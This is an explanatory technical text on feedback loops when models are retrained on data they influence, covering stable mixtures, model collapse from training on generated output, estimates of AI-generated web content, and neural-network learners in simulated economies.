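With the penalty, the influence of the starting model also dies out when m and b drift, provided the size of b stays below some fixed limit under 1 + δ. Two platforms that started with different models therefore end up with the same one. If the drift follows the seasons, the models settle into a yearly cycle. The linear rule can also apply when the probability of an outcome responds to predictions along a curve. Suppose a model predicts the log-odds of a click (the logarithm of the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click). If the true log-odds are m + b × predicted log-odds, retraining with the usual loss for probabilities follows the unpenalised linear rule exactly.

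### Recovering b from three models

While the predictions are still changing, b can be calculated from three successive models, because each change in the prediction is b/(1 + δ) times the one before. Once the system reaches its fixed point, the predictions give no information about b. Suppose the predictions for the video are 56.5, 28.5 and 16.5, with δ = 6. The changes are −28 and −12, and their ratio is 3/7. Multiplying by 1 + δ gives b = 3. The update rule then gives the signal as 7 × 28.5 − 3 × 56.5 = 30.

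Hardt proposes using these values to jump straight to the model that would be stable without a penalty, at m/(1 − b). This saves time when b is below 1. But if m is 30 seconds and b is 3, the formula gives −15 seconds. This prediction is self-consistent, since 30 + 3 × (−15) = −15, but watch time can't be negative. If all videos have b = 3, the formula also reverses the ranking, because the video with the largest m gets the most negative prediction. When feedback is strongly self-reinforcing, the useful result is m, which an operator could rank by directly.

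The method is exact only if the operator has unlimited data and m stays constant. If interest in a video rises from 30 seconds to 40 and then to 45 on a platform with no feedback and no penalty, the changes of 10 and 5 give b = 0.5, when the true value is 0. Noise distorts the estimate more the longer the operator waits, because the changes shrink as the model converges. The best time to measure b is therefore just after a large change to the model.

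### Rescaling after every round

If only the ranking matters, the operator can rescale the predictions instead of penalising them. After each retraining, it divides all predictions by a common factor so that their root mean square is 1. Each retraining adds the signal to the predictions again but only passes on the part unrelated to the signal. Rescaling shrinks both parts equally, so the signal's share grows.

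Hardt measures the remaining error as the angle between the predictions and the signal, which is 0° when they are proportional. If the signal has overall size s and b is positive, each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle by at most b/(s + b). With s = 1 and b = 9, predictions that start at a right angle to the signal come within 10° of it in at most 24 rounds, or two years of monthly retraining.

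The guarantee holds for any positive b, from any starting point except the exact opposite of the signal. It doesn't extend to self-defeating feedback. With s = 1 and b = −3, for example, a perfect ranking is exactly reversed every round. Hardt's version for uneven feedback also requires the feedback to change only the scale of the signal's pattern, which generally isn't the case if each video has its own b.

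### Mixtures of models

Hardt's convergence results assume that each round's best prediction is a linear function of the previous one, so they don't cover the school's jump. A penalty with δ = 1 or more would make the school's retraining settle, but at a prediction of 1/2 or less, where no pupil gets tutoring and all fail. Without a penalty, the school has no single stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, let the operator choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture induces.

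Their method comes from the theory of online learning, in which a learner picks a model in each round and then sees that model's loss. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best if used in every round. A no-regret algorithm makes the regret per round shrink towards zero, even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the data. Gradient descent with shrinking steps is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is convex, and so is refitting on all past data if the loss is strongly convex.

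People who react to a model are such an opponent, though usually a less hostile one. Suppose the operator has deployed T models and draws one of them at random, with equal probability, for every new prediction. On average, the data this mixture induces look like the operator's records, because each recorded outcome came from the model then in use. On those records, no fixed model beats the operator's sequence of models by more than the regret per round, so no fixed model beats the mixture by more than that on the mixture's own data. The argument does not depend on how people respond, so it covers jumps and any value of b. It does require bounded losses, and the standard algorithms also need limits on the model's parameters.

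The shortfall is the amount by which the best fixed model would beat the mixture. With gradient descent, the shortfall after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√T if the loss is convex and to log(T)/T if it is strongly convex. With the constants for the school example, the shortfall is guaranteed to be below 0.01 after 90,000 rounds at the slower rate and after about 770 rounds at the faster one.

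In the school, if the first prediction is 0, refitting on all past results gives predictions of 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, which approach 1/2. Over 100 rounds the average squared error is 0.275, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed prediction. This gap of 0.025 is about half the theorem's upper limit. Retraining on only the newest results gets every pupil wrong, so the average squared error is 1 and the gap stays at 0.75.

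The pupils' results still alternate between pass and fail. Pupils fail when the model predicts exactly 1/2, and they get tutoring and pass when it predicts slightly more. A teacher who knew which model was in use could predict every result correctly. The mixture still counts as stable because the definition compares it only with fixed models.

### Fewer deployments

A platform that can release only a few dozen models a year could not realistically run ninety thousand rounds, even if it collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of deployments to roughly d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted shortfall.

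They start from a different proof that nearly stable mixtures exist. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a mixture and a rival picks a fixed model to beat it. If the rival had to move first, the other player could copy the rival's model and lose nothing. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, implies that the order of moves doesn't matter, so some mixture does almost as well even when the rival moves second.

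To find the mixture, the operator deploys a model and measures the average slope of the loss on the data that model induces. The slope rules out part of the range of models to try next. When little of the range is left, the operator computes how much weight to give each model already deployed, which takes no further deployments.

For the school, this amounts to repeated halving. A prediction of 1/2 leads to a fail, so the next prediction is 3/4. That leads to a pass, as do the next three predictions, 5/8, 9/16 and 17/32. An equal mixture of 1/2 and 17/32 has a shortfall of 0.016, so five deployments do better than 100 rounds of averaging. Each further deployment roughly halves the shortfall but never brings it to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that exact stability is sometimes unattainable even with mixtures.

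The improvement is large only for small models. For a model with a thousand parameters and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 7,000 deployments if we ignore constants, which would take nearly two centuries at three a month. Farina and Perdomo also prove that in the worst case no method can do much better at this accuracy. The results in both papers require the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, which is generally false for neural networks. Without convexity, even approximate stability can be impossible. In one of their examples, every mixture has a shortfall of at least 1/4.

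When influence is weak, mixtures aren't necessary. If the loss is strongly convex and the ratio is 1 or less, the operator can average the parameters of the models in the mixture and deploy the result as a single stable model. This requires a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture, which the new method produces if it collects enough data per deployment. Averaging works even when the ratio is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. It doesn't work in the school, where the response jumps. The average of 1/2 and 17/32 is just above 1/2, so every pupil would get tutoring and pass, and the next refit would predict 0.

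### Several learners at once

Predictors can change each other's data, as when banks share applicants or navigation apps share roads. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a bank that tightens its approval threshold, which sends more applicants to its rivals and so changes the data they learn from. Earlier convergence results for this situation required the squares of the learners' ratios to add up to less than 1. If every bank has a ratio of 0.3, those results guarantee that retraining converges with 11 banks but not with 12.

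The no-regret argument doesn't require such a limit. Farina and Perdomo apply it to each bank separately and treat the other banks as part of the environment. If every bank uses a no-regret algorithm, none of them could have done much better on its own records with one fixed model. But the mixture is joint, so to reproduce it, all the banks would have to draw the same past month and use their models from that month. If they drew months independently, they would combine models that were never used together, and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

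The older limit is still useful for measuring uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues assume it to derive confidence intervals for each bank's model in each round. A sampling error in one round changes the applicants that the banks see in the next, so each interval has to account for the errors from all earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues also define a Nash equilibrium for the banks, the counterpart of performative optimality, in which each bank considers its own model's effect on its applicants and takes the other banks' models as given. In a stable equilibrium, by contrast, each bank's model only has to fit the applicants it gets.

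Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to data that depend on every earlier model, as when a listener's taste reflects years of recommendations. In this setting, the guarantee covers only the sequence of models the operator deployed, because drawing an old model and deploying it again would start a new history.

### What stability promises when b is above 1

Economists would call a loop with b = 1.2 unstable, but the no-regret theorem covers it, and both can be right. For example, if m is 0 and predictions must lie between −10 and 10, the correct forecast is 0. If the first prediction is 1, retraining on the newest batch raises it to the upper limit in 13 rounds. The outcome is then 12, and the best permitted prediction is still 10, so retraining no longer changes the model. The model counts as stable even though its predictions will always be 2 too low.

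If the operator refits on all past data instead, the prediction needs about 65,000 rounds to reach the limit. After 1,000 rounds it has risen only to 4.3, and every outcome so far has been 20% above its prediction. A mixture of these 1,000 models is already almost perfectly stable. Its average squared error is 0.54, and the best fixed prediction would lower that by less than 1%, because the outcomes kept rising and no single number fits them well. E-stability concerns whether predictions return to the correct forecast, and here they don't. The theorem promises only that no fixed prediction would have fitted the records much better. (These figures are calculations from the linear equation, not published results.)

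A user of a stable mixture therefore can't assume that any particular forecast is right, even on average. The guarantee also doesn't cover what would have happened if the operator had deployed the rival model, because people would have reacted to that model and produced different data.

A single stable model has a stronger guarantee. If it is flexible enough and no limit restricts it, its forecasts are right on average. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that it can still be the worst model available. This can happen even when the model's influence is weak enough for retraining to converge. For example, if a forecast of p gives an event the probability 0.2 + 0.6p, retraining converges to a forecast of 50%, which has the highest average squared error of any possible forecast.

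None of these methods makes ordinary retraining return to the equilibrium m/(1 − b) when b is above 1. The penalty changes the loop by weakening the feedback. With δ = 6, the corrected forecast is seven times the deployed prediction, and it follows the usual equation with a feedback coefficient of 3/7 instead of 3, which makes the loop E-stable. A central bank does something similar when it raises interest rates by more than the rise in expected inflation. A platform could get the same effect without a penalty by making a video's placement depend less on its predicted watch time.

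## Generative models trained on their own output

A generative model produces text or images that resemble its training data. People publish much of this output online, where developers collect training data, so a new model may be trained partly on older models' output. When this happens repeatedly, the models' output can become less varied and less accurate, which is called model collapse.

The loop fits the equation used so far. The prediction is now a distribution, such as how often each word follows a given phrase, and each sample from the model is an outcome. If the next model trains only on such samples, the average outcome equals the prediction, so m = 0 and b = 1. Every prediction is then a fixed point, even a wrong one. Hardt points out that a model retrained on unlimited samples of its own output would not change. With a limited number, each model differs slightly from the last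 by chance, and nothing in the loop corrects the difference.

### Errors that add up

Suppose the real data follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first model estimates the mean and variance from 100 real examples, and each later model estimates them from 100 samples from the previous model.

With a variance of 1, the average of 100 samples typically differs from the true mean by about 0.1. If the variance stayed at 1, each generation would add another independent error of that size, and after 100 generations the model's mean would typically be off by about 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes this process as a random walk in which the number of samples determines the step size.

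However, the variance tends to shrink from its initial value of 1. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such a model, chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. It estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. The samples are closer on average to their own mean than to the true mean, so with 100 samples the estimate is on average 1% too small. The expected variance falls by another 1% each generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

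A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, removes this bias but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Yet its expected value never changes, as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) explain in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. Both are true because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. A rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves 96% of the original, so the variance shrinks in a typical run, while a few runs with huge variances keep the average constant. After 100 generations, the median variance works out at about 36% of the original with the correction and 13% without it.

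Larger samples slow the loss of variance. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations before the variance nearly vanishes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation. With a million samples per generation, the expected maximum-likelihood variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37% of its initial value.

Words disappear in a similar way. If each model reproduces the word frequencies in its training data, a rare word that is missing from one generated dataset gets probability zero in the next model and never returns. If the process continued forever, only one word would be left. A word that occurs once in the original corpus has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generated copy. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word with c occurrences survives k generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−c/k), so a word with 1,000 occurrences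 has more than a 99.99% chance of lasting 100 generations.

These rates assume a model that fits its data almost perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues list two further sources of error, which more samples don't remove. The model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best fit.

### Keeping old samples

With b = 1, keeping old data makes the steps of the random walk smaller, but it can't pull the mean towards the truth, because the multiplier 1 − g(1 − b) is 1 whatever the gain. The table, calculated from the linear equation, gives the expected squared error in the mean as a multiple of the first model's error, with the variance held at 1.

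| Training data for each generation | Error after 100 generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Newest samples only, same number each time | 100 | keeps growing |
| Newest samples only, number rising in proportion to the generation | 5.2 | keeps growing, slowly |
| Newest samples only, number doubling each time | 2 | 2 |
| All samples so far | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Newest batch only, one tenth of it fresh real data | 5.3 | 5.3 |
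| All data so far, one tenth of each new batch real | 0.8 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the second batch makes up half of the data, the third batch a third, and so on. The errors therefore add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The model stops drifting, but it never returns to where it started, so its errors from the first few generations are permanent.

The doubling schedule works almost as well in theory, but its hundredth dataset would have to be 2^99 times as large as the first. Xu and colleagues prove that if developers discard old data and add no real data, the number of samples has to grow faster than linearly with the generation number, and faster still if the estimates are biased.

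### Adding real data

If a share λ of each new dataset is real, the average outcome is λ × truth + (1 − λ) × prediction. So m is λ × truth, b is 1 − λ, and the fixed point m/(1 − b) is the truth. Any positive λ makes b less than 1, so retraining converges on average even if the developer uses only the newest batch.

With λ = 0.1, each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the gap halves in about seven generations. In the Gaussian example with 100 samples, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the true value, whereas without real data it falls towards zero. The mean keeps fluctuating because each batch brings new sampling error, and its expected squared error settles at about five times that of a model trained on 100 real examples.

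The real data also have to be new. If the developer adds the same original examples every time, training pulls the model towards those examples, including any chance quirks of the original sample.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

The experiment that made model collapse widely known used the replacement schedule in the table's first row. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model read each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote the next 64. These continuations became the training set for the next model. The researchers ran the whole sequence five times.

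Perplexity is a score for how badly a model predicts the real articles. Fine-tuning on real text lowered it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text instead left it 20 to 28 points higher. When every generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the increase was minor.

Sampling error was probably not the only cause. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random, so each generation favoured typical text even without sampling error. Later models did produce more text that was likely under the first model, but they also produced some that the first model would almost never have generated, which suggests that other errors were accumulating too.

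Sina Alemohammad and colleagues compared three training loops: one with only generated data, one that also kept a fixed set of real data, and one that added fresh real data in each round. They found only the loop with fresh real data avoided degradation, according to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024).

A fixed set of real data can still be enough to keep retraining stable. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* that retraining stays near the best available model if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. They also retrained an image model on photographs of faces. With half real and half generated images, quality stayed similar to that of a model retrained only on real images, while a model retrained only on its own images got visibly worse. The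 two findings are compatible, because a loop can settle at a quality below that of its first model.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers rarely throw away their old data. They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each generated dataset replaced the last, the models predicted held-out stories worse with every generation. When the researchers instead added the generated stories to all the earlier data, the later models did as well as the first or better.

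Accumulating data also gives later models more to train on, so the researchers ran a version in which newly generated data replaced the earlier data but the dataset grew just as fast. Performance still fell, although more slowly (second row of the table), so the original data mattered as well as the quantity. The "real" stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" here only means that the data came from outside the loop.

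On a dataset of 200,000 images of celebrity faces, however, accumulation only slowed the degradation. The later models still varied the main features of a face but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

These experiments are now dated. Their language models had at most 125 million parameters, and most of the training loops added no new human data after the start. Later research has focused on how quickly models collapse and how much new data prevents it.

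### How little real data is enough

A web crawl usually contains old pages, new human writing and new generated text, without reliable labels to tell them apart. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies this mixture for Gaussian data. Each round adds a batch of real and generated data to the training pool, and the model fits the whole pool without distinguishing real data from generated data.

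They proved that the model converges to the truth exactly when the following sum is infinite:

(real share of the batch) × (batch's share of the pool), added up over all rounds

Each term is the share of the pool that is both new and real. With batches of equal size, the second factor is roughly 1/t, which is the gain. Any constant real share passes the test, even 1%. A real share that shrinks to zero also passes if it shrinks slowly enough, for example like 1/log t but not like 1/√t. If no real data arrive after the first batch, the squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value, consistent with the fourth row of the table.

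Hardt derives a matching condition for language models that predict the next token. With unlimited data in each round, the starting point's influence on a model trained on an accumulating pool fades to zero exactly when the same sum is infinite. If the developer keeps only the newest batch, the shares of real data alone must add up to infinity, unless some round uses only real data. This requirement is weaker because the developer has discarded the old mistakes, and a share of 1/√t would meet it. Hardt's calculation leaves out sampling error, which would build up with limited data as the real share shrank toward zero.

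Both conditions describe long-run behavior. If the share of real data stays constant while the pool grows, Hardt's gap shrinks as t^(−λ), which is the power law for equal weighting with b = 1 − λ. At λ = 0.1, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as much data.

The effect of noise also carries over. Turgeman and Tirer found that if less than half of each new batch is generated, the squared error falls as fast as it would with only real data, apart from a constant factor. Above half, it falls more slowly. This is the same as the economists' second threshold, at b = 0.5. That link comes from comparing the formulas and is not a published result. If 90% of each batch is generated, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data. If 99% is generated, it takes about 10^15 times as much, so convergence then has no practical value.

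In simulations that started with 20 real samples and added a mix of 10 real and generated samples per round, the error rose at first. It rose by 25% when 90% of the new samples were generated and by 62% when 99% were. With 99%, the error was still far from zero after 100,000 rounds.

Turgeman and Tirer then retrained a diffusion model, the most common type of image generator, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Image quality rose above its starting level whenever the new data included some real images, but more slowly when there were fewer. When a large share of the new data was generated, quality stopped improving after a while, which the Gaussian theory doesn't predict. They suggest that their simple training procedure may be responsible.

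Other work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This may differ from the Gaussian result because of where the synthetic data come from. If they always come from the same flawed source, more data reduces the noise but not the source's errors, and the model's accuracy reaches a limit. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the generated data improve as the model does. The web probably contains both kinds, since text from a 2023 chatbot stays online after better models have replaced it.

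*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) uses a geometric analysis of the training process to argue that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

### Fine detail in diffusion models

A model that distorts its output in the same way every time may not return to the true distribution, even if its training set includes real data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) finds such a distortion in a standard feature of diffusion models. These models start from random noise and remove it gradually. Developers stop the process slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable, and this leaves a little noise in every image. If some of these images enter the next training set, the next model learns the leftover noise and adds its own.

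Khelifa and colleagues proved that, with otherwise perfect training and a constant share λ of fresh real data, the models converge quickly to a single limiting distribution. This distribution is a mixture of copies of the real data smoothed once, twice, three times and so on, where the copy smoothed k + 1 times has weight λ(1 − λ)^k. With λ = 0.1, the average number of smoothing passes is ten.

The smoothing hardly affects coarse features, such as the average, and removes much more of the fine ones, such as separate peaks or unusual tails. Each level of detail effectively has its own b. For a feature of degree n, where a higher degree means finer detail, b is (1 − λ) × e^(−n × s/2), where s is the point at which the model stops removing noise. The fixed point keeps this fraction of the feature:

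λ × e^(−n × s/2) / (1 − b)

For example, if s = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, a single pass preserves 99.5% of a degree-1 feature and 95% of a degree-10 feature. Repeated training lowers these figures towards limits of 95% and 66%. A larger share of real data reduces the loss, but no share below 100% stops it from compounding. Khelifa and colleagues instead propose stopping later with each generation, so that s shrinks towards zero. They prove that this recovers the true distribution if training is otherwise perfect. In practice, the instability that made developers stop early limits how fast s can shrink.

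An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested the theory over eight generations, with shares of real data from 10% to 90%. As predicted, the models settled faster with more real data, and those with the least lost the most fine detail. The early stop did not cause that loss, because it adds visible grain to images, whereas the trained models made them smoother. The experiment supports the general picture that errors compound and then level off, but in real models imperfect training may matter more than the mechanism in the proof.

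### How much of the web is generated

Estimates of how much web content is AI-generated differ widely, partly because some count everything online and others only new material. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, then by 8.1 points a year.

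*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. It used the same archive and one of the same detectors as Visokay and colleagues. Language doesn't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more generated text in English than in other languages. One difference is that Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for the generated text it misses and the human writing it flags by mistake. That correction depends on how well the detectors' measured error rates apply to ordinary web pages, so the true figure is uncertain.

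For a training loop, the share among new pages matters more. Bestvater and colleagues put it at over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, the Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that these are not a random selection. A separate study of the Internet Archive found that about 35% of new websites were at least partly AI-generated by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the highest estimate, from the company Graphite, which found that the share of new English articles that are mainly AI-generated has stayed at about half since early 2025.

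These figures would put λ for new web text somewhere between 0.5 and 0.65, on the safer side of Turgeman and Tirer's threshold but close to it. The comparison is rough because some of these studies count a page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished as generated, although most of its content may be new. Generated text can also contain facts that no model had before, because people put them into their prompts. But if the generated share keeps rising at the pace that Visokay and colleagues measured, new text could pass the threshold within a few years.

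### Filtering and selection

Developers can raise λ by removing generated pages from web data before training. One simple filter is to prefer well-connected websites. Visokay and colleagues found generated text on 11.6% of pages from the most central domains, those with the most links from other important sites, compared with 27.5% for the least central.

At today's shares of generated data, a perfect detector of such data would improve accuracy surprisingly little. If 35% of new data are generated, the Gaussian theory implies that identifying all of it would help about as much as doubling the amount of data. If the share were 90% to 95%, Turgeman and Tirer calculate that a perfect detector would help about as much as having a thousand times as much data, for a pool of a million samples. Real detectors make mistakes, and they may also discard unusual human writing, including some of the rare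 material most at risk early in collapse.

Selection also changes the retraining map. People generate several images and publish the one they like, or ask a chatbot for a program and keep it only if it works. Their choices add outside information even if every published item is synthetic. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) notes that earlier work had prevented degradation by adding fresh real data or using a verifier to select the synthetic data.

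The result depends on which outputs people prefer to publish. Suppose a model produces unlimited samples with variance 1, and the chance of publication follows a bell curve with variance 9, centred on people's favourite value. In the first round, the model's average moves a tenth of the way towards the favourite, so b is 0.9 and the loop pulls the average towards that value. The variance also falls by a tenth. After nine rounds, the distance and the variance have both halved, and after 81 rounds each is a tenth of its original value. Selection by taste therefore gives the loop a fixed point at what people like, which may not be the truth, and reduces variety even without sampling error.

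Selecting for correctness is safer, since program tests can remove wrong answers regardless of style. Such selection can still reduce variety if the model solves most problems the same way and rarely produces a correct alternative.

Developers also generate training data on purpose. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) cites a 2026 guide from the company Hugging Face to producing trillions of synthetic tokens. Developers can avoid the conditions of the collapse experiments by, for example, having a model rewrite human documents, so that much of the content still comes from outside the model.

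### Does collapse threaten real training?

The disagreement is partly about how to define "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model collapses if its error grows without limit. By that definition, accumulating data prevented collapse in their theory, and would do so even if the model permanently lost some detail. Shumailov and colleagues count the disappearance of rare events as early collapse, and Khelifa and colleagues use the word for a limiting distribution that may be quite close to the true one.

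The case against alarm is strong if collapse means that models become useless. The severe failures happened when researchers discarded all the human data, which developers have no reason to do. Archives of the web from before 2022 still exist, people continue to write, and training sets have grown. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models, whose training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version to 15 trillion in the third. Turgeman and Tirer observe that generative models have kept improving dramatically while the web has filled with their output.

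That improvement doesn't show that generated text is harmless, because better algorithms and more computing power could hide the harm. The average scores that developers usually report can also miss the loss of rare knowledge, such as a language with few speakers or an uncommon medical condition. The same theory that rules out unlimited degradation predicts slower learning once most new data are generated, which is a real problem but much less severe than "collapse" suggests.

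None of the experiments described here measured harm in a deployed model. Outside the laboratory, researchers have measured a change in the text that future models may learn from. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as frequent on recent web pages as in 2023, and that some words chatbots favour, such as "delve", had more than doubled in frequency. The Internet Archive study found that AI text was making the web more uniform and more cheerful. To find out whether this harms new models, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the generated pages and one without, and compare them on rare subjects as well as on average.

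## Neural networks and reinforcement learners in simulated economies

Most convergence theorems for adaptive learning assume that people forecast with a linear regression. A neural network can fit almost any curve, so it can represent equilibria that a linear regression can't. Economists have replaced the people in model economies with neural networks to find out whether learners also reach those equilibria. Some of these networks only forecast, while others choose how much to spend or save by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring higher rewards.

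### How a forecasting network learns

A neural network turns inputs into a prediction using adjustable numbers called weights. Ashwin, Beaudry and Ellison (2024), in *Neural Network Learning for Nonlinear Economies*, study a simple kind with a single hidden layer of nodes. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The prediction is a weighted sum of what the nodes pass on. With one input, this gives a line with a kink wherever a node switches on. Their main example forecasts inflation from the current economic shock:

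forecast = v₁ × (u₁ + shock) + v₂ × max(u₂ + shock, 0) + v₃ × max(u₃ + shock, 0)

The network has to learn six weights. The values of u₂ and u₃ place the two kinks, and the v's set the slopes.

After each period, gradient descent changes every weight in proportion to the latest forecast error and to that weight's effect on the forecast. The step size is 1/t, as in least squares with equal weighting. Stochastic approximation therefore applies again and gives a differential equation for the whole set of weights, θ:

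dθ/dτ = average of (outcome − forecast) × (effect of the weights on the forecast)

This equation replaces dφ/dτ = T(φ) − φ. As with E-stability, an equilibrium is learnable if every eigenvalue of the derivative of the right-hand side has a negative real part. Unlike T(φ) − φ, the new equation's right-hand side can be zero while forecasts are still wrong. For example, if a node outputs zero for every input, its weights no longer affect the forecast, so gradient descent stops changing them.

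### An inflation target with a range

In the example economy, the central bank keeps its interest rate unchanged while inflation is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, it raises or lowers the rate by h times the excess. The rest is a New Keynesian model like the one used earlier for interest-rate rules, with β set to 1. Combining its equations gives a feedback coefficient b of 1 + λs inside the range and (1 + λs)/(1 + hλs) outside it. If λs = 1 and h = 5, b is 2 inside the range and 1/3 outside, so mistaken forecasts reinforce themselves only while the bank keeps its rate unchanged.

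The shock takes one of six values between −2 and 2. Each period it either keeps its value or jumps to one of the other five. In the equilibrium that Ashwin and colleagues examine first, inflation stays inside the range under the two mildest shocks and leaves it under the other four.

If each period's shock were independent of the last, b would be 2 a third of the time and 1/3 otherwise. Its average would be 0.89, which is below 1, so the equilibrium would be learnable. But if shocks tend to repeat, a forecast made during a mild shock is more likely to be tested during another mild shock, when b is 2. Under the conditions that Ashwin and colleagues derive, the equilibrium is then learnable only if the chance of a repeat stays below 2/7, or about 29%. If the bank reacts less strongly, with h = 3, the limit falls to 1/6, which means no persistence at all. Even an infinitely strong reaction would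 raise the limit only to 37.5%. Ashwin and colleagues derived these conditions as necessary ones and checked numerically that they are also sufficient.

The three-node network can represent this equilibrium exactly whenever it exists. Above the limit, gradient descent still moves its weights away from the correct values. A larger network wouldn't help, because the problem comes from the economy's feedback. The ordinary E-stability test gives exactly the same limits for a learner with no network at all, who keeps a separate average for each of the six shocks. (This equivalence is a calculation from the model's equations, not a published result.)

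Learning may still be too slow to reach an equilibrium that passes the test in practice. With h = 5 and a 25% chance of a repeat, the largest eigenvalue of T's derivative for that simple learner is 0.96. Halving an error would then take more than 200 million times as much data, according to the power law for equal weighting.

### Which equilibrium the network finds

When the chance of a repeat is above 7/12, or about 58%, there are equilibria in which inflation is never inside the range. The bank is always reacting in these equilibria, so b is always 1/3 and the network can learn them. With a 75% chance of a repeat, even the mildest shocks put inflation at about 1.16 or −1.16 in one such equilibrium. At least two others exist for the same economy, and the network's starting weights determine which one it reaches. For repeat chances between 29% and 44%, only the original equilibrium exists,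 and the network can't learn it. Between 44% and 58%, neither the original nor the alternatives exist. The analysis doesn't show where learning leads in either case.

Ashwin and colleagues also simulated a richer version in which output depends on its own past value. They gave the network 32 nodes and repeatedly retrained it on long simulated samples until its weights settled. When 75% of last period's output carried over, inflation kept returning to the middle of the range. At 95%, inflation spent most of its time near one of two resting points outside that range and crossed it only briefly. In both cases, the final forecasts passed a demanding statistical test of rationality, which checks whether their errors could have been predicted from information available at the time.

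Interest rates that cannot fall below zero cause similar problems. In a standard model with this limit, each round of retraining made the network's forecasts more pessimistic, and the network never reached an equilibrium. Ashwin and colleagues then added government spending that rises when inflation falls, which limits how far the economy can fall. With this change, the network learned an equilibrium in which the economy spends long periods either near the inflation target or in a slump. The learned dynamics move the economy away from a third steady state between these two.

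### Sunspots

In economics, a sunspot is a random signal that affects the economy only because people expect it to. Suppose forecasters add c × signal to their inflation forecast. Inside the target range b is 2, so inflation changes by 2c × signal. These forecasts are correct on average only if the signal's effect tends to halve from one period to the next, after accounting for the chance that inflation leaves the range. When this condition holds, every value of c is self-consistent because the T-map sends c to itself, as it does for a generative model trained only on its own output.

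Ashwin and colleagues conclude that the network can't learn a sunspot equilibrium, because nothing pulls c back to its old value after a disturbance. This alone doesn't mean that sunspots would disappear, since nothing pulls c towards zero either. In this model, however, sunspots can exist only if the chance of a repeated shock is above 37.5% (for λs = 1), and above that same level the equilibrium inside the range can't be learned, however strongly the bank reacts. Learning would therefore drive inflation out of the range, and outside it b is too small to sustain a sunspot. This last step is again a calculation from the model, not a published result.

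The simulations with 32 nodes produced no sunspots either, but a standard statistical test wrongly indicated them. On 10,000 periods of data from the economy with 95% carry-over, it favoured a model with sunspots by odds of roughly 20 to 1. The test compares two linear models, and neither describes an economy that moves between two resting points. An analyst studying a deployed system could make the same mistake by attributing swings to collective mood when they come from a nonlinear response to the system's forecasts.

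### A household that reached every steady state

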